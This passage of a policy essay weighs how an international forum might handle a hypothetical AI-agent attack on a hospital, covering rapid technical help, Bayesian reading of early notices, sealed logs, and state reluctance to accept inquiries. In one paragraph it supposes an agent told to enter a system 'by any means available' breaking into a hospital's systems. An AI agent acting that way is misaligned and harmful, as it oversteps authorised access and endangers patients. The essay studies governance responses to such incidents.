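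In the first two days, the hospital needs someone to call for technical help much more than it needs a commission. A 72-hour deadline may be fine for a written report, but it is far too slow for advice on how to undo the damage. During WannaCry, some British hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. The forum should therefore have a separate duty to send technical help immediately, and the rules should state that sending help is not an admission of responsibility.

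An early warning also changes what B's officials should believe. Suppose they initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that A would send a prompt, detailed notice after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, because such details are hard to fake. The officials should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 80% if they receive a notice and lower it to 20% if they don't.

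The same notice is less convincing between more hostile rivals. If B's officials had initially thought there was only a 20% chance that it was an accident, the notice would raise their estimate to 50%. They would need the investigators' evidence to become much more confident, which is why the sealed logs matter so much.

The forum doesn't stop B from restricting chips on day 10. It can't overrule B's legislature, and the pressure to act after a death would be enormous. At best, it delays B's departure and makes the claim of a deliberate attack harder to sustain after day 30. If B imposed the restrictions anyway, the forum would pass the test of continued work but fail the spillover test.

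Less convenient facts would also strain it. The logs might show that an engineer told the agent to get into a system by any means available, without mentioning a hospital. That falls between an accident and an attack, and the three investigators could disagree about it in good faith. Or the company might have been working for A's military. A would then have to choose between withholding the logs, which would make it look guilty, and revealing a secret programme to its rival.

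If A had ordered the attack, a competent inquiry would give B proof and a better reason to retaliate. A government that expects to use AI agents against foreign infrastructure has little reason to accept automatic inquiries, and both the United States and China have intelligence services that break into foreign networks. The two governments may insist that inquiries not be triggered by anything an intelligence service might do. The attack on the hospital would be covered only if both governments were willing to give up attacking hospitals or were confident that they would never be caught.
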